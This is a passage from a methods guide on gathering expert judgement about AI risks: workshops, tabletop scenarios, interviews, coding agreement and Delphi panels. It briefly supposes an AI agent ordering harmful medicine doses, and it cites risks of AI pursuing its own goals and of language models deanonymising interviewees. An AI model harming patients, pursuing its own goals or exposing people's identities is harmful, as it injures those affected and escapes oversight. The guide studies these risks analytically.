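
Each group needs someone whose only task is to take notes. At the semiconductor workshop, every group had a facilitator and a separate observer. In the violet teaming pilot, the moderators, who were also organisers, led the scenario, answered questions and documented the discussion. That takes fewer people, but a moderator who is busy leading the discussion will miss things, and no one else is taking notes that could fill them in.

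A good write-up lets readers distinguish what participants said from how the organisers interpreted it. The semiconductor researchers used quotation marks only for words that participants had written themselves. They also stated that the nine categories of challenge came from participants, while the three broad "tensions" were the researchers' own synthesis. One tension was between national self-sufficiency in chips and environmental goals. Readers can therefore accept that participants worried about duplicate factories without assuming that they all endorsed the larger argument.

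The organisers should then send the draft to the participants and ask them to correct errors, point out omissions and record any dissent. This limits the organisers' control over the text, but it also gives participants a chance to remove things they now regret saying. For example, a company employee who admitted during the workshop that a safeguard had failed may later want the admission removed. Where confidentiality allows, organisers can keep the original point and add the later objection.

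Many meetings on AI governance use the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use the information they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, where that person works or who else attended. The Rule helps people speak without committing their employers, but the others in the room still know who said what, so a junior official may still hesitate to contradict a minister's adviser.

When a report doesn't name speakers, readers cannot judge a claim by its source. "One participant said that companies rarely test for this" is stronger evidence from a head of testing than from a professor who heard it secondhand. Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing the mix of participants. *AI Security Priorities*, for instance, reports that its workshop had seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Speakers can also let the organisers publish their words. *The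 Ashby Workshops* (2026), a report by the non-profit Fathom on its three-day convening, includes only quotations that the speakers explicitly allowed.

A workshop report can name participants without revealing what each of them thinks. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop under the Chatham House Rule on how the world should assess AI risks scientifically. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) presented the results the following month. It lists 24 authors and includes a note that "authorship does not imply agreement with every point".

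The note made it easier for people with different views to publish quickly. But readers cannot tell whether all 24 authors or only 13 supported one of the paper's main recommendations, that a body of independent scientists should assess the risks of advanced AI every year, separately from a broader UN process. An anonymous vote on each recommendation would have shown how many did without breaking the Rule.

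### The AI Security Priorities Workshop

The workshop behind *AI Security Priorities* followed much of this procedure. Its organisers, from RAND and the security company Irregular, wanted to rank projects that could make AI systems more secure. They invited 30 experts to preliminary interviews, held five of them, and drew up a list of 60 projects. The 14 participants received this list in advance, along with background material and scoring instructions. At the workshop they brainstormed more projects, and the organisers merged the duplicates. Participants then individually rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5 and discussed their reasons in small groups.

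Some of these choices protect well against deference. Participants scored the projects before explaining their reasons, so a senior official could not persuade the others to give a high score. The organisers mixed sectors and expertise in each group, and gave every group a trained facilitator, a note-taker and the same facilitation guide. The brainstorming was less well protected, since the published method mentions no private writing beforehand.

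The bigger weakness is that the published method includes no second rating. If a participant explained during the discussion that another team had almost finished one of the projects, the others could not lower their scores. The mixed groups may have brought out facts that only one person knew, but too late to affect the ranking.

The starting list may also have strongly influenced the final one, which contained 68 projects, only eight more than the organisers began with. Perhaps the organisers had already thought of nearly everything, or perhaps a list of 60 discouraged participants from looking further. The organisers could have found out by asking half the participants for ideas before showing them the list.

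It matters who wrote the list because Irregular sells security audits and red-teaming (simulated attacks that test a system's defences), and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and auditing protocols ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. The report discloses the conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method could have favoured such results. This review is a useful safeguard, but reviewers of a finished study cannot add the projects that a different team would have listed.

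Because of the scoring method, small changes in the scores could have altered the exact order. The organisers converted scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect the descriptions in the scoring guide, then averaged them. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems came first with 46.89, just ahead of intelligence sharing with AI companies at 46.75.

With whole-number scores and at most 14 raters, an average of 46.89 is possible only if nine people rated the project and their points totaled 422. The published average and standard deviation fit four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one of those 5s had been a 4, the average would have dropped to 36.89 and the project would have fallen from first place to seventh. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which projects this group took seriously, but it doesn't show that one of the leading projects matters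 more than another.

To calculate cost-effectiveness, the organisers divided average importance by the product of the effort required and one more than the number of existing efforts. Seven other experts estimated the effort in individual interviews. An online collection of security guidance scored only 8.75 for importance but ranked first for cost-effectiveness, while the deterrence strategy ranked well outside the top ten. Organisers who ask participants for "priorities" without specifying importance or cost-effectiveness could get either ranking.

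After the workshop, individual experts wrote the sections on each priority, using their own knowledge and research as well as the discussion. The group therefore produced the ranking, but the specific proposals under each heading reflect only the judgement of the experts who wrote them.

### What a second or third day adds

A second day gives the organisers a night to merge ideas, check the notes and prepare a draft. Participants can correct the draft the next morning, while they still remember what they meant, and rate the ideas again with a clearer head. People who have had dinner together may also admit things they would not say to strangers. A longer meeting can include tasks that build on each other, such as identifying problems on the first day and working out solutions on the second.

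The main problems with a multi-day workshop are expense and attendance. Senior people can rarely spare two or three days, and those who stay throughout may be the ones with the most time or the strongest interest in the result. At the semiconductor workshop, participants mapped risks and wrote recommendations on the first day, then imagined ideal futures and ways to reach them on the second. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* reports 13 participants on the first day and 11 on the second in its main text, but 12 on each day in an appendix table. Either way, only six of the 18 participants attended both days.

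The organisers briefed the second day's participants on the first day's results and used them as the starting point. This linked the two days' work, but about half the people in the room were planning around problems they had not helped to identify. They had heard the organisers' summary without the arguments behind it. If they accepted the list, it might have been out of agreement or politeness. The organisers could have asked the newcomers to write down their own main concerns before the briefing, then compared those with the first day's list.

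The researchers acknowledge that the two-day workshop established what should change and who should act, but not how the measures would work in detail. Each day lasted five hours. Participants spent two of them presenting their own work and about two on group activities, which left only about four hours in total for six activities. The presentations may have helped people learn who knew what, but sending them in advance would have freed up time without adding a day.

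The Ashby Workshops used their three days to cover a wide range of subjects, from fraud to relations with China, through panels, workshops and simulations. Participants included policymakers, technologists, business leaders, labour advocates, faith communities and national security experts. In one session, participants designed an independent body to rate AI products for children. They concluded only at the end that the most dangerous interactions would be ones that no rating system anticipates. A shorter session might have stopped at the design. However, Fathom's report gives neither the number of participants nor any votes, so readers cannot tell how many people shared that conclusion.

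### Scenario and tabletop exercises

In a scenario exercise, participants work through an imaginary situation with specific facts and constraints. In a tabletop exercise, they play roles, such as a minister or a company's head of security, and talk through their decisions as events unfold. The organisers of the hospital workshop could announce that an AI agent has ordered ten times the usual dose of a blood thinner for 40 patients on a Sunday night. Participants would have to say who notices, who can switch the agent off and who calls the families.

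Scenario exercises are good at revealing gaps in plans and unclear responsibilities. For example, participants may agree that a hospital should be able to stop its AI agent, and discover only during the exercise that the night manager thinks the software company has the password while the company thinks the hospital has it. General discussion rarely gets to this level of detail because nobody has to act.

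The violet teaming pilot used three linked scenarios of about an hour each. Groups first advised the US Department of Defense on which AI capabilities would most improve biosurveillance. They then played well-resourced attackers deciding whether those capabilities would help them cause harm. Finally, they played government officials who had to deploy the system and deal with the weaknesses they had found. The organisers told everyone about all three stages at the start. They believe this made participants more candid about the risks, since they knew they would have a chance to address them.

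During the exercise, policy experts noticed that one group's proposal required legal powers that the agency in the scenario did not have, and the group revised it. Another group worried that an intruder could make the system display a false laboratory result, so it proposed telephoning the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. According to *Violet Teaming in Practice*, participants thought of this only when they looked beyond the AI system to how people would use it.

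Groups also concluded that the proposed AI capabilities would be of little use for designing a biological weapon and would complicate an attacker's work. They were more concerned that someone could flood the system with false alarms to hide a real attack. That concern is a good reason to examine false alarms more closely. The discussion is weaker evidence that the weapons risk is low, because the groups only talked about an attack for an hour and nobody tested what the capabilities could do.

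It is hard to decide how much detail a scenario should include. The violet teaming organisers left parts of the attack scenario open. Some groups lost time debating what to focus on, but these open-ended discussions also produced the most original ideas. Organisers who want to test a particular plan should settle more of the facts in advance and give every group the same ones, so that they can compare the results.

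People can easily mistake the outcome of an exercise for a forecast. At the Ashby Workshops, one scenario asked participants to respond to AI that could effectively replace every job by 2030. They arrived thinking about unemployment insurance and retraining, and left asking what human participation in the economy is for. This change of perspective may be valuable, but the date was part of the organisers' premise, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether AI will reach that point by 2030.

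Role-play is also hard to interpret, because participants act on their own beliefs about what the party they represent wants. Participants in a simulated negotiation between the United States and China concluded that moments of American technological advantage may be the best opportunities for diplomacy, because China then has the most to gain from talks. Real negotiators have instructions from home, careers to protect and information that the players lack, and another group of players with the same briefing might have ended in deadlock.

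Adding detail to a scenario also makes it feel more likely, even though it becomes less probable. If a scenario depends on five developments in a row, and each has a 70% chance once the previous one has occurred, the whole sequence has only about a 17% chance of happening. Participants who have spent an afternoon working through it may remember it as the natural course of events.

Organisers can get more from an exercise by running it with several groups. If four groups face the same medicine error and three cannot work out who is allowed to switch off the agent, the hospital has a gap to fix, even if the error is unlikely. To follow up on the negotiation result, researchers could instead check whether past rivals were more willing to negotiate when they were behind, or ask specialists on China to estimate the chance of talks under different conditions.

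## Interviewing experts

A night manager who keeps quiet about a missing password in front of the chief executive may explain the problem in a private interview, where the researcher has time to ask how it arose and who else knows. However, the findings then depend on one interviewer's questions and on how the researchers later sort the answers.

Researchers call the usual mix of set questions and free follow-ups a semi-structured interview.

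### Preparing and holding the interview

Researchers first write a question guide. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that could take over AI research. Their guide had 14 core questions in three parts, covering how such systems might develop, what companies would do with them, and what risks and rules might follow. Interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, which allows three or four minutes per question. After a prediction, the interviewer often asked what evidence would change the participant's mind, which is hard to answer without being specific.

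Interview guides often move from the concrete to the general. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) asked students about one occasion when they needed help with their studies, then about their feelings, and finally for general reflections. The same order suits experts. An employee asked "Is your company's safety testing adequate?" is likely to give a verdict and then defend it, while asking "What happened the last time you tested a model?" gives the researcher facts to judge.

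An interview guide can also influence participants' answers. Field and colleagues asked participants about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, before asking whether they expected an "intelligence explosion", in which that acceleration sustains itself. The interviewer described the scenario to anyone who did not know it, so some participants may have drawn on it in their answers. Points that participants raise unprompted therefore deserve more weight. For example, before the interviewer raised the subject, two participants said that a company keeping its best models for internal use would be a warning sign.

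Piloting an interview guide shows which questions people misunderstand. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, tested its guide on two machine-learning researchers and left those interviews out of the analysis. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teamers, reworded and reordered its questions after the first two interviews.

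The interviewer asks for consent before the first question. Field and colleagues read aloud a script explaining that participants could skip questions, that recordings would be deleted, and that quotations would identify people by occupation and type of institution. Participants had 48 hours to withdraw or change their answers before the researchers anonymised the transcript, and they could review their quotations before publication.

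Recording an interview preserves the exact words, while notes preserve only what the interviewer thought important at the time. Recording also frees the interviewer to listen, but some people speak more cautiously when they know they are being recorded. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work in companies, the interviewer recorded 22 of 26 conversations and took notes in the other four.

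### Turning transcripts into themes

The researchers then code the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages. If a participant says rivals would copy a released model, the passage might get the label "competitive advantage". Some codes come from the research questions and others from reading the transcripts. For *Studying People to Study AI*, the lead researcher drafted the codes using both sources, and two colleagues refined them by coding independently.

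Next, the researchers group related codes into themes. For example, Field and colleagues grouped the codes "competitive advantage" (which came up in 12 interviews), "limited compute" (10) and "security" (6) as reasons for companies to keep research-capable models to themselves.

The researchers should then look for interviews that do not fit their themes. One of Field and colleagues' main themes is a divide between AI companies, where most researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research, and universities, where more people saw major obstacles. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap. Researchers can use such exceptions to refine a theme. If the optimistic academics all worked on coding agents, for example, the subject of people's research might explain their views better than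 where they work.

Researchers can also use new interviews to test an interpretation. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examines how state officials in North Carolina govern AI. After a first wave of interviews, the researchers added a category for constraints on officials' decisions, such as short staffing and legal uncertainty, because official documents rarely mention them. They then checked their revised account with a second wave of interviews.

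### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people may code the same passage differently, so researchers often have both code a sample and compare the results. For example, two coders might each decide whether each of 100 passages expresses distrust of regulators.

| | Second coder marks it | Second coder does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder marks it** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **First coder does not** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
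| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 passages, so their raw agreement is 80%. But two people who each marked half the passages by tossing a coin would also agree quite often. On average, both would mark 25 passages and both would leave another 25 unmarked, which makes 50% agreement without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

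κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The coders' kappa was 0.6, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a theme is rare. If, out of 100 passages, both coders mark 5, neither marks 75, and each marks 10 that the other does not, raw agreement is still 80%. But each coder now marks only 15 passages, so they would agree on 74.5% by chance (0.15² + 0.85²), and kappa falls to about 0.22. The coders agree mostly on where the theme is absent, and they agreed on only 5 of the 25 passages that at least one of them marked.

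In a study by Guven and colleagues, two coders gave identical scores for relevance to 93% of answers, but kappa was only 0.41 because nearly every answer got the top score, which made chance agreement high. When the coders scored how specific the answers were, they gave identical scores to only 53%, yet kappa was 0.63. This was because the scores varied more and the study used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for scores that are close but not identical.

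A high kappa does not show that a code is valid, because both coders may make the same mistake, such as taking "we care deeply about safety" as evidence of good practice. But without any check on agreement, readers cannot tell how far the results depend on one person's reading. In Field and colleagues' study, one author developed all the codes, and the AI model Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The paper reports no comparison with a second coder. Its abstract states that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve advanced models for internal use. In the main text, 10 of the 20 people with a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, while four expected public release and six had mixed views. The abstract's figure may rest on a looser definition, but it gives a different impression of the group than the figures in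 the main text.

### When to stop, and what the counts mean

Many researchers stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which new interviews add no new themes. *Results-Actionability Gap* continued interviewing until the patterns became repetitive. Other researchers set the number of interviews by "information power", as *Between Niti and Nyaya* did. By this standard, a study needs fewer interviews if its question is narrow and its participants know the subject well.

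Saturation does not show that a sample is representative. If a researcher interviews only safety specialists who recommended one another, the themes may start repeating after six conversations because the specialists have read the same papers, even though a labour lawyer might have raised something new in the seventh. Even random selection can miss a minority view. If one expert in ten holds a view, there is a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that a random sample of 12 experts will include nobody who holds it.

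For similar reasons, a count such as "7 of 12 interviewees said" is a weak estimate of a field's opinion. If the 12 were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 85%. But interviewees are rarely a random sample, and many of those invited decline. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 20 of the 25 who took part named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Anywhere from 11% to 97% of those invited might agree, by the calculation used earlier for non-response.

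When seven of 12 interviewees raise a point, the other five may not disagree with it. In a semi-structured interview, some people never get the question and others run out of time. Five of the 25 participants in Field and colleagues' study clearly preferred transparency rules to fixed limits on AI capabilities, often without being asked, but the other 20 did not necessarily prefer fixed limits. Because these numbers count only the people who raised a point, they are better evidence of what interviewees are thinking about than of how many agree.

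### Interviews with AI researchers and evaluators

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, mostly about risks from advanced AI. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation did not mention AI safety, which should have made it less likely that only worried people would reply. But Gates reports that the response rate was very low and that this biased the sample towards friendly people.

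Gates also presented arguments for concern and discussed them with the participants. Five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The transcripts are therefore a good source on how researchers respond to those arguments, but a poorer one on what they thought beforehand.

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, and five people from elsewhere in industry and from non-profits. Participants offered several explanations for the divide between companies and universities. Company researchers had seen progress inside the companies, and they described leaders who encouraged discussion of self-improving AI. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, where someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like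 a crackpot. Participants also said that believers are more likely to join the companies, and that the companies need to impress investors.

The interviews cannot show which explanation matters most, but researchers could investigate this by surveying people before and after they move from a university to an AI company. If their expectations change only after the move, selection cannot be the whole explanation.

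Participants disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One difficulty they identified is that a precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, may stop reflecting the danger it is meant to track, while a vague one is hard to enforce.

*Studying People to Study AI* interviewed 17 volunteers: six technical researchers, five who study AI in its social setting, four who work in governance and two who work on questions of value. The interview guide covered their work, their collaborations and the use of research on human participants. In the accompanying survey, technical researchers tended to value such research less. In the interviews, however, many of the technical researchers criticised their own field for reducing harm to a single score.

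Interviews are less suited to producing numbers. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* reports interviews with 24 policy experts about a tool for scoring AI laws. The experts found the weights of the tool's criteria too abstract to criticise numerically, so the study concentrated on their comments about concepts and design.

Studies of how organisations evaluate AI are often small because few people do this work. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting test results, used 12 interviews with people recruited through the researchers' own networks, including staff who run evaluations at government agencies. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a way to document how evaluators work, drew on half-hour interviews with people from external testing organisations, an AI company and government. The researchers dropped two of the ten participants, who had spoken off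 the record, because they could not confirm in time how to attribute their words.

### Company staff and officials

Published documents leave out much of what company staff know. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses companies' published plans for managing severe risks. It gives the chipmaker NVIDIA 75% for risk culture and quotes NVIDIA's description of interviewing engineering teams to find early warning signs. A researcher would have to ask someone at the company whether these interviews happen and what managers do with the answers. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because so little information is public.

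Confidentiality agreements keep many insiders from taking part in interviews. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) reports that suitable practitioners often declined for this reason. Of the 12 who were interviewed, some skipped questions to comply with their agreements. People under the strictest agreements are probably missing altogether, so the companies with the least to hide may be overrepresented in such studies.

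An outsider may not know which agreements limit what an interviewee can say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI did so after journalists revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise the company. Interviewers should therefore ask what each participant is free to discuss. The interview guide in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) invites participants to say when they are not permitted to answer. A recorded refusal is more informative than a vague reply because it shows readers what information is missing.

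Company staff and officials may give rehearsed answers. A head of policy who has repeatedly told parliamentary committees that "safety is our top priority" will probably tell an interviewer the same. It helps to ask about a particular event, for example when the team last delayed a release, who objected, and what happened next. The interviewer can put the same questions to an engineer and a former employee, then compare their accounts with dated documents. If all three people describe the same delay, that is much stronger evidence than general assurances that the company takes delays seriously.

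Quotations can identify speakers even without their names. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) changed the job titles of city employees and removed exact sums of money. It also left participant numbers off sensitive quotations, because a reader who can link several remarks to the same number may work out who the speaker is. *Minimum Viable Ethics* let participants choose separately whether it could disclose their company, team and role.

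Anonymity may be impossible within a single organisation. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) studied eight employees of a company where the lead researcher was the AI governance officer, and the participants' colleagues could guess who had said what. The company checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not edit the findings.

AI has made transcripts much harder to anonymise. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had redacted and published. Twenty-four of the interviews mentioned a published work, and Li used language models with web search to identify the specific publication in six of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts and that the redaction was a courtesy, not a privacy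 safeguard.

Removing more names from a transcript may not be enough to keep an expert anonymous. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so that they could check whether AI models identified each person correctly. The best models identified almost half of them. When they masked named entities, such as organisations and places, in a sample of the transcripts that models could identify, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of cases. Wen and Li chose people who had a public presence online, but most AI experts have one too. Researchers who promise anonymity should generally publish short, checked quotations rather than whole transcripts.

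### Interviews conducted by AI

Language models can now hold interviews too. Anthropic (2025) used its model Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about AI at work, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Claude drafted the questions for human researchers to edit, held the conversations and helped analyse the transcripts. In December 2025 the company invited Claude users to a similar interview. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. If each interview lasted the advertised 10 to 15 minutes, the total was 13,000 to 20,000 hours.

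Interviews on this scale can pick up uncommon experiences and let researchers compare regions, which 25 interviews cannot do. They can also explore the reasons behind an answer more fully than a questionnaire can. Many users first said they wanted AI to make them more productive, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, some talked about having time for their families.

The scale does not make the sample representative, because the participants were active users of the product. Anthropic acknowledges that this, and asking about hopes before fears, may have made the answers more positive. People may also describe their own behaviour inaccurately, however many are interviewed. In the earlier study, 65% of the professionals said AI's main role in their work was to collaborate with them rather than do tasks for them. In Anthropic's data on actual Claude use, only 47% of tasks were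 classed as collaborative. The two figures count different things and come from different people, but the gap is a reason not to treat self-reports as records of behaviour.

Guven and colleagues ran a randomised comparison, in which 41 students had a typed interview with either a person or a small language model.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 21 |
| Average number of questions answered | 31 | 14 |
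| Average total length of answers (characters) | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Average length of one answer (characters) | 112 | 150 |
| Average specificity, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI collected 65% more text in a similar time because it took about 3 seconds to produce a question, compared with 39 for a person. The extra text does not necessarily contain more insight. The differences in answer length and specificity were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points in specificity. Interviewees may have skipped questions because people find it easier to refuse a machine, or because they tired of its repeated follow-ups.

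An earlier test, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), compared six interviews by humans with five by an AI. The AI accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer, while the humans accounted for 94% of the lapses in active listening. Both experiments used models far weaker than today's, so current systems may probe much better. However, the human interviewers were students or had only basic training, and those in the comparison by Guven and colleagues worked entirely by text chat, so they could not use their voice or build trust face to face. Neither experiment compares an AI with a specialist who notices an engineer hesitate before saying that something was tested, and who knows enough to ask which test was used.

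Confidentiality also makes it harder to use AI interviewers with insiders. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT through their own accounts, and the researchers could not control how the platform stored or used the conversations. Guven and colleagues avoided this problem by running their model on their own computers. Researchers who want to ask staff at several competing AI companies about failed safeguards would need to run their own model too, since few employees would describe such a failure to a chatbot owned by a competitor.

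## Running a Delphi study

The anonymous rounds of a Delphi study let experts correct one another with less pressure to agree. A private interview avoids that pressure entirely, but gives colleagues no chance to point out an expert's mistakes.

### The rounds

Suppose a health ministry asks 100 experts how vulnerable hospitals are to failures by AI agents that order medicines. In the first round, each expert gives a rating from 1 to 5 and explains it. Some organisers instead start with an open question, such as what could go wrong, and turn the answers into a list of items to rate. According to *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a review of Delphi studies in medical research, most organisers skip the open question and supply their own list, which may give too much weight to what they already consider important.

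The organisers then send everyone a chart of the ratings, along with the reasons participants gave. One comment might explain that nurses routinely click past safety alerts. Because the comments are anonymous, the engineers who read it can't defer to the writer's rank, but they also can't tell whether the writer has ever worked on a ward.

In the next round, panellists keep or change their ratings in light of what they have read. In a variant called estimate-talk-estimate, they discuss the question between rounds but still submit their answers anonymously. This clears up misunderstandings faster, but OTexts' *The Delphi method* warns that the loudest person may have too much influence.

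Organisers should decide before the first round when they will stop. *Do's and Don'ts in Mealtime Management for People with Oropharyngeal Dysphagia*, a study of swallowing disorders, set a limit of two rounds in advance, because further rounds lead more people to drop out and may force a consensus. If the ministry continued until 90% of its panel agreed, it might reach that figure by wearing out the people who disagreed. Extra rounds also take time, which is one reason some researchers now simulate panels with AI models.

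Another option is to stop when the ratings stop changing, but stable ratings do not necessarily agree. If half the panel rates hospitals 1, half rates them 5, and nobody changes their rating in the next round, the ratings are stable but the panel is divided. *Peri-operative pain management in major lower extremity amputation in vascular Surgery* therefore reports agreement and stability separately. Its panel strongly agreed on 32 of 44 statements, and agreement on nearly all of those changed by less than 10% between the second and third rounds. By contrast, *Global health governance performance during Covid-19, what needs to be changed?* treats unchanged scores from almost all panellists as a sign of consensus, even though the panellists might have kept opposing scores.

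### Seeking agreement or disagreement

A conventional Delphi study is designed to produce agreement, or at least a group estimate that participants have had a chance to correct. This makes sense for a question with a right answer, such as how much the largest AI training run will cost in 2030. The question of whether governments should regulate access to computing power has no such answer, because it depends partly on what people value.

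Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970. Its organisers recruit people who are likely to disagree, ask them which options are desirable and which are feasible, and report the arguments for each. A policy Delphi can succeed even if the panel ends up as divided as it began, provided readers learn what the panellists disagree about.

Researchers have also used the method to decide what to study. For the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part. The experts answered four open questions, and the organisers merged their suggestions into a list. Twelve of the experts then rated the items for importance and feasibility. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress scored highest for importance, at 4.62 out of 5, but only eight people rated it.

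Some panels fail to agree even when the organisers hope they will. In *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) ran a three-stage study to find out which issues experts considered most important and what should be done about them. They reported the lack of a clear consensus as their most striking finding.

### The study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used a conventional Delphi to compare 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They found experts through a database of conference participants, authors and referrals, as well as through nominations, a public form and professional networks. Of those who took part, 79% completed all three rounds, but the response rate to invitations was low, so the non-response bounds described earlier are wide.

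For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
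| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, experts had to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by the highest severity level that any of those harms reached. An outcome can therefore count as catastrophic even if nobody dies. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% risk of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing harm on a scale that "could kill millions". But an expert who expected cyberattacks to cost $150 billion and kill no one would also have raised that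 figure.

Experts gave answers for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts who claimed relevant knowledge | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
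|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI spreads inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation is a separate risk.

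The intervals show how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether such experts are too pessimistic as a group. They also overlap so much that the order of the five risks is uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so that risk may not belong among the 18 above that level.

Average severity is a cruder measure. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, the researchers number the levels from 1 to 5 and weight each by its probability. If *p*ₖ is the probability of level *k*, then

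average severity = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅.

A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic, although a government would probably treat the two very differently. In the study, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both scored 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophe differed by about five percentage points.

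With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates for five risks stayed above 10%: the top three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Only 34 experts claimed relevant knowledge of environmental harm. The study described the mitigation scenario in a single sentence, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The fall in the estimates therefore can't show how much any particular policy would help.

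The researchers also let every expert choose up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts chose them. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' choices but 20th for average severity, perhaps because experts worry about things that the harm scale does not capture well.

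### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel distinguished between the people who would suffer from AI risks and those who should deal with them. On five-point scales, AI users and people affected by AI decisions had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but the affected people had median responsibility ratings of only 2 or 3 for most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations had the highest responsibility ratings, generally 4 or 5. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly scored 2 for vulnerability.

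One panellist argued that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Not everyone agreed that developers should carry so much of the burden. Another panellist, commenting on discrimination, compared developers to knife makers, who would end up selling blunt knives if the law held them responsible for stabbings.

Saeri and colleagues used two conditions to decide whether the panel had reached consensus on a rating. At least 90% of responses had to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. Two possible sets of ratings from the health ministry's 100 experts show how this works:

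| | Rated 5 | Rated 4 | Rated 3 | Median | Within one point of median | On median | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel A** | 62 | 30 | 8 | 5 | 92% | 62% | Yes |
| **Panel B** | 55 | 37 | 8 | 5 | 92% | 55% | No |

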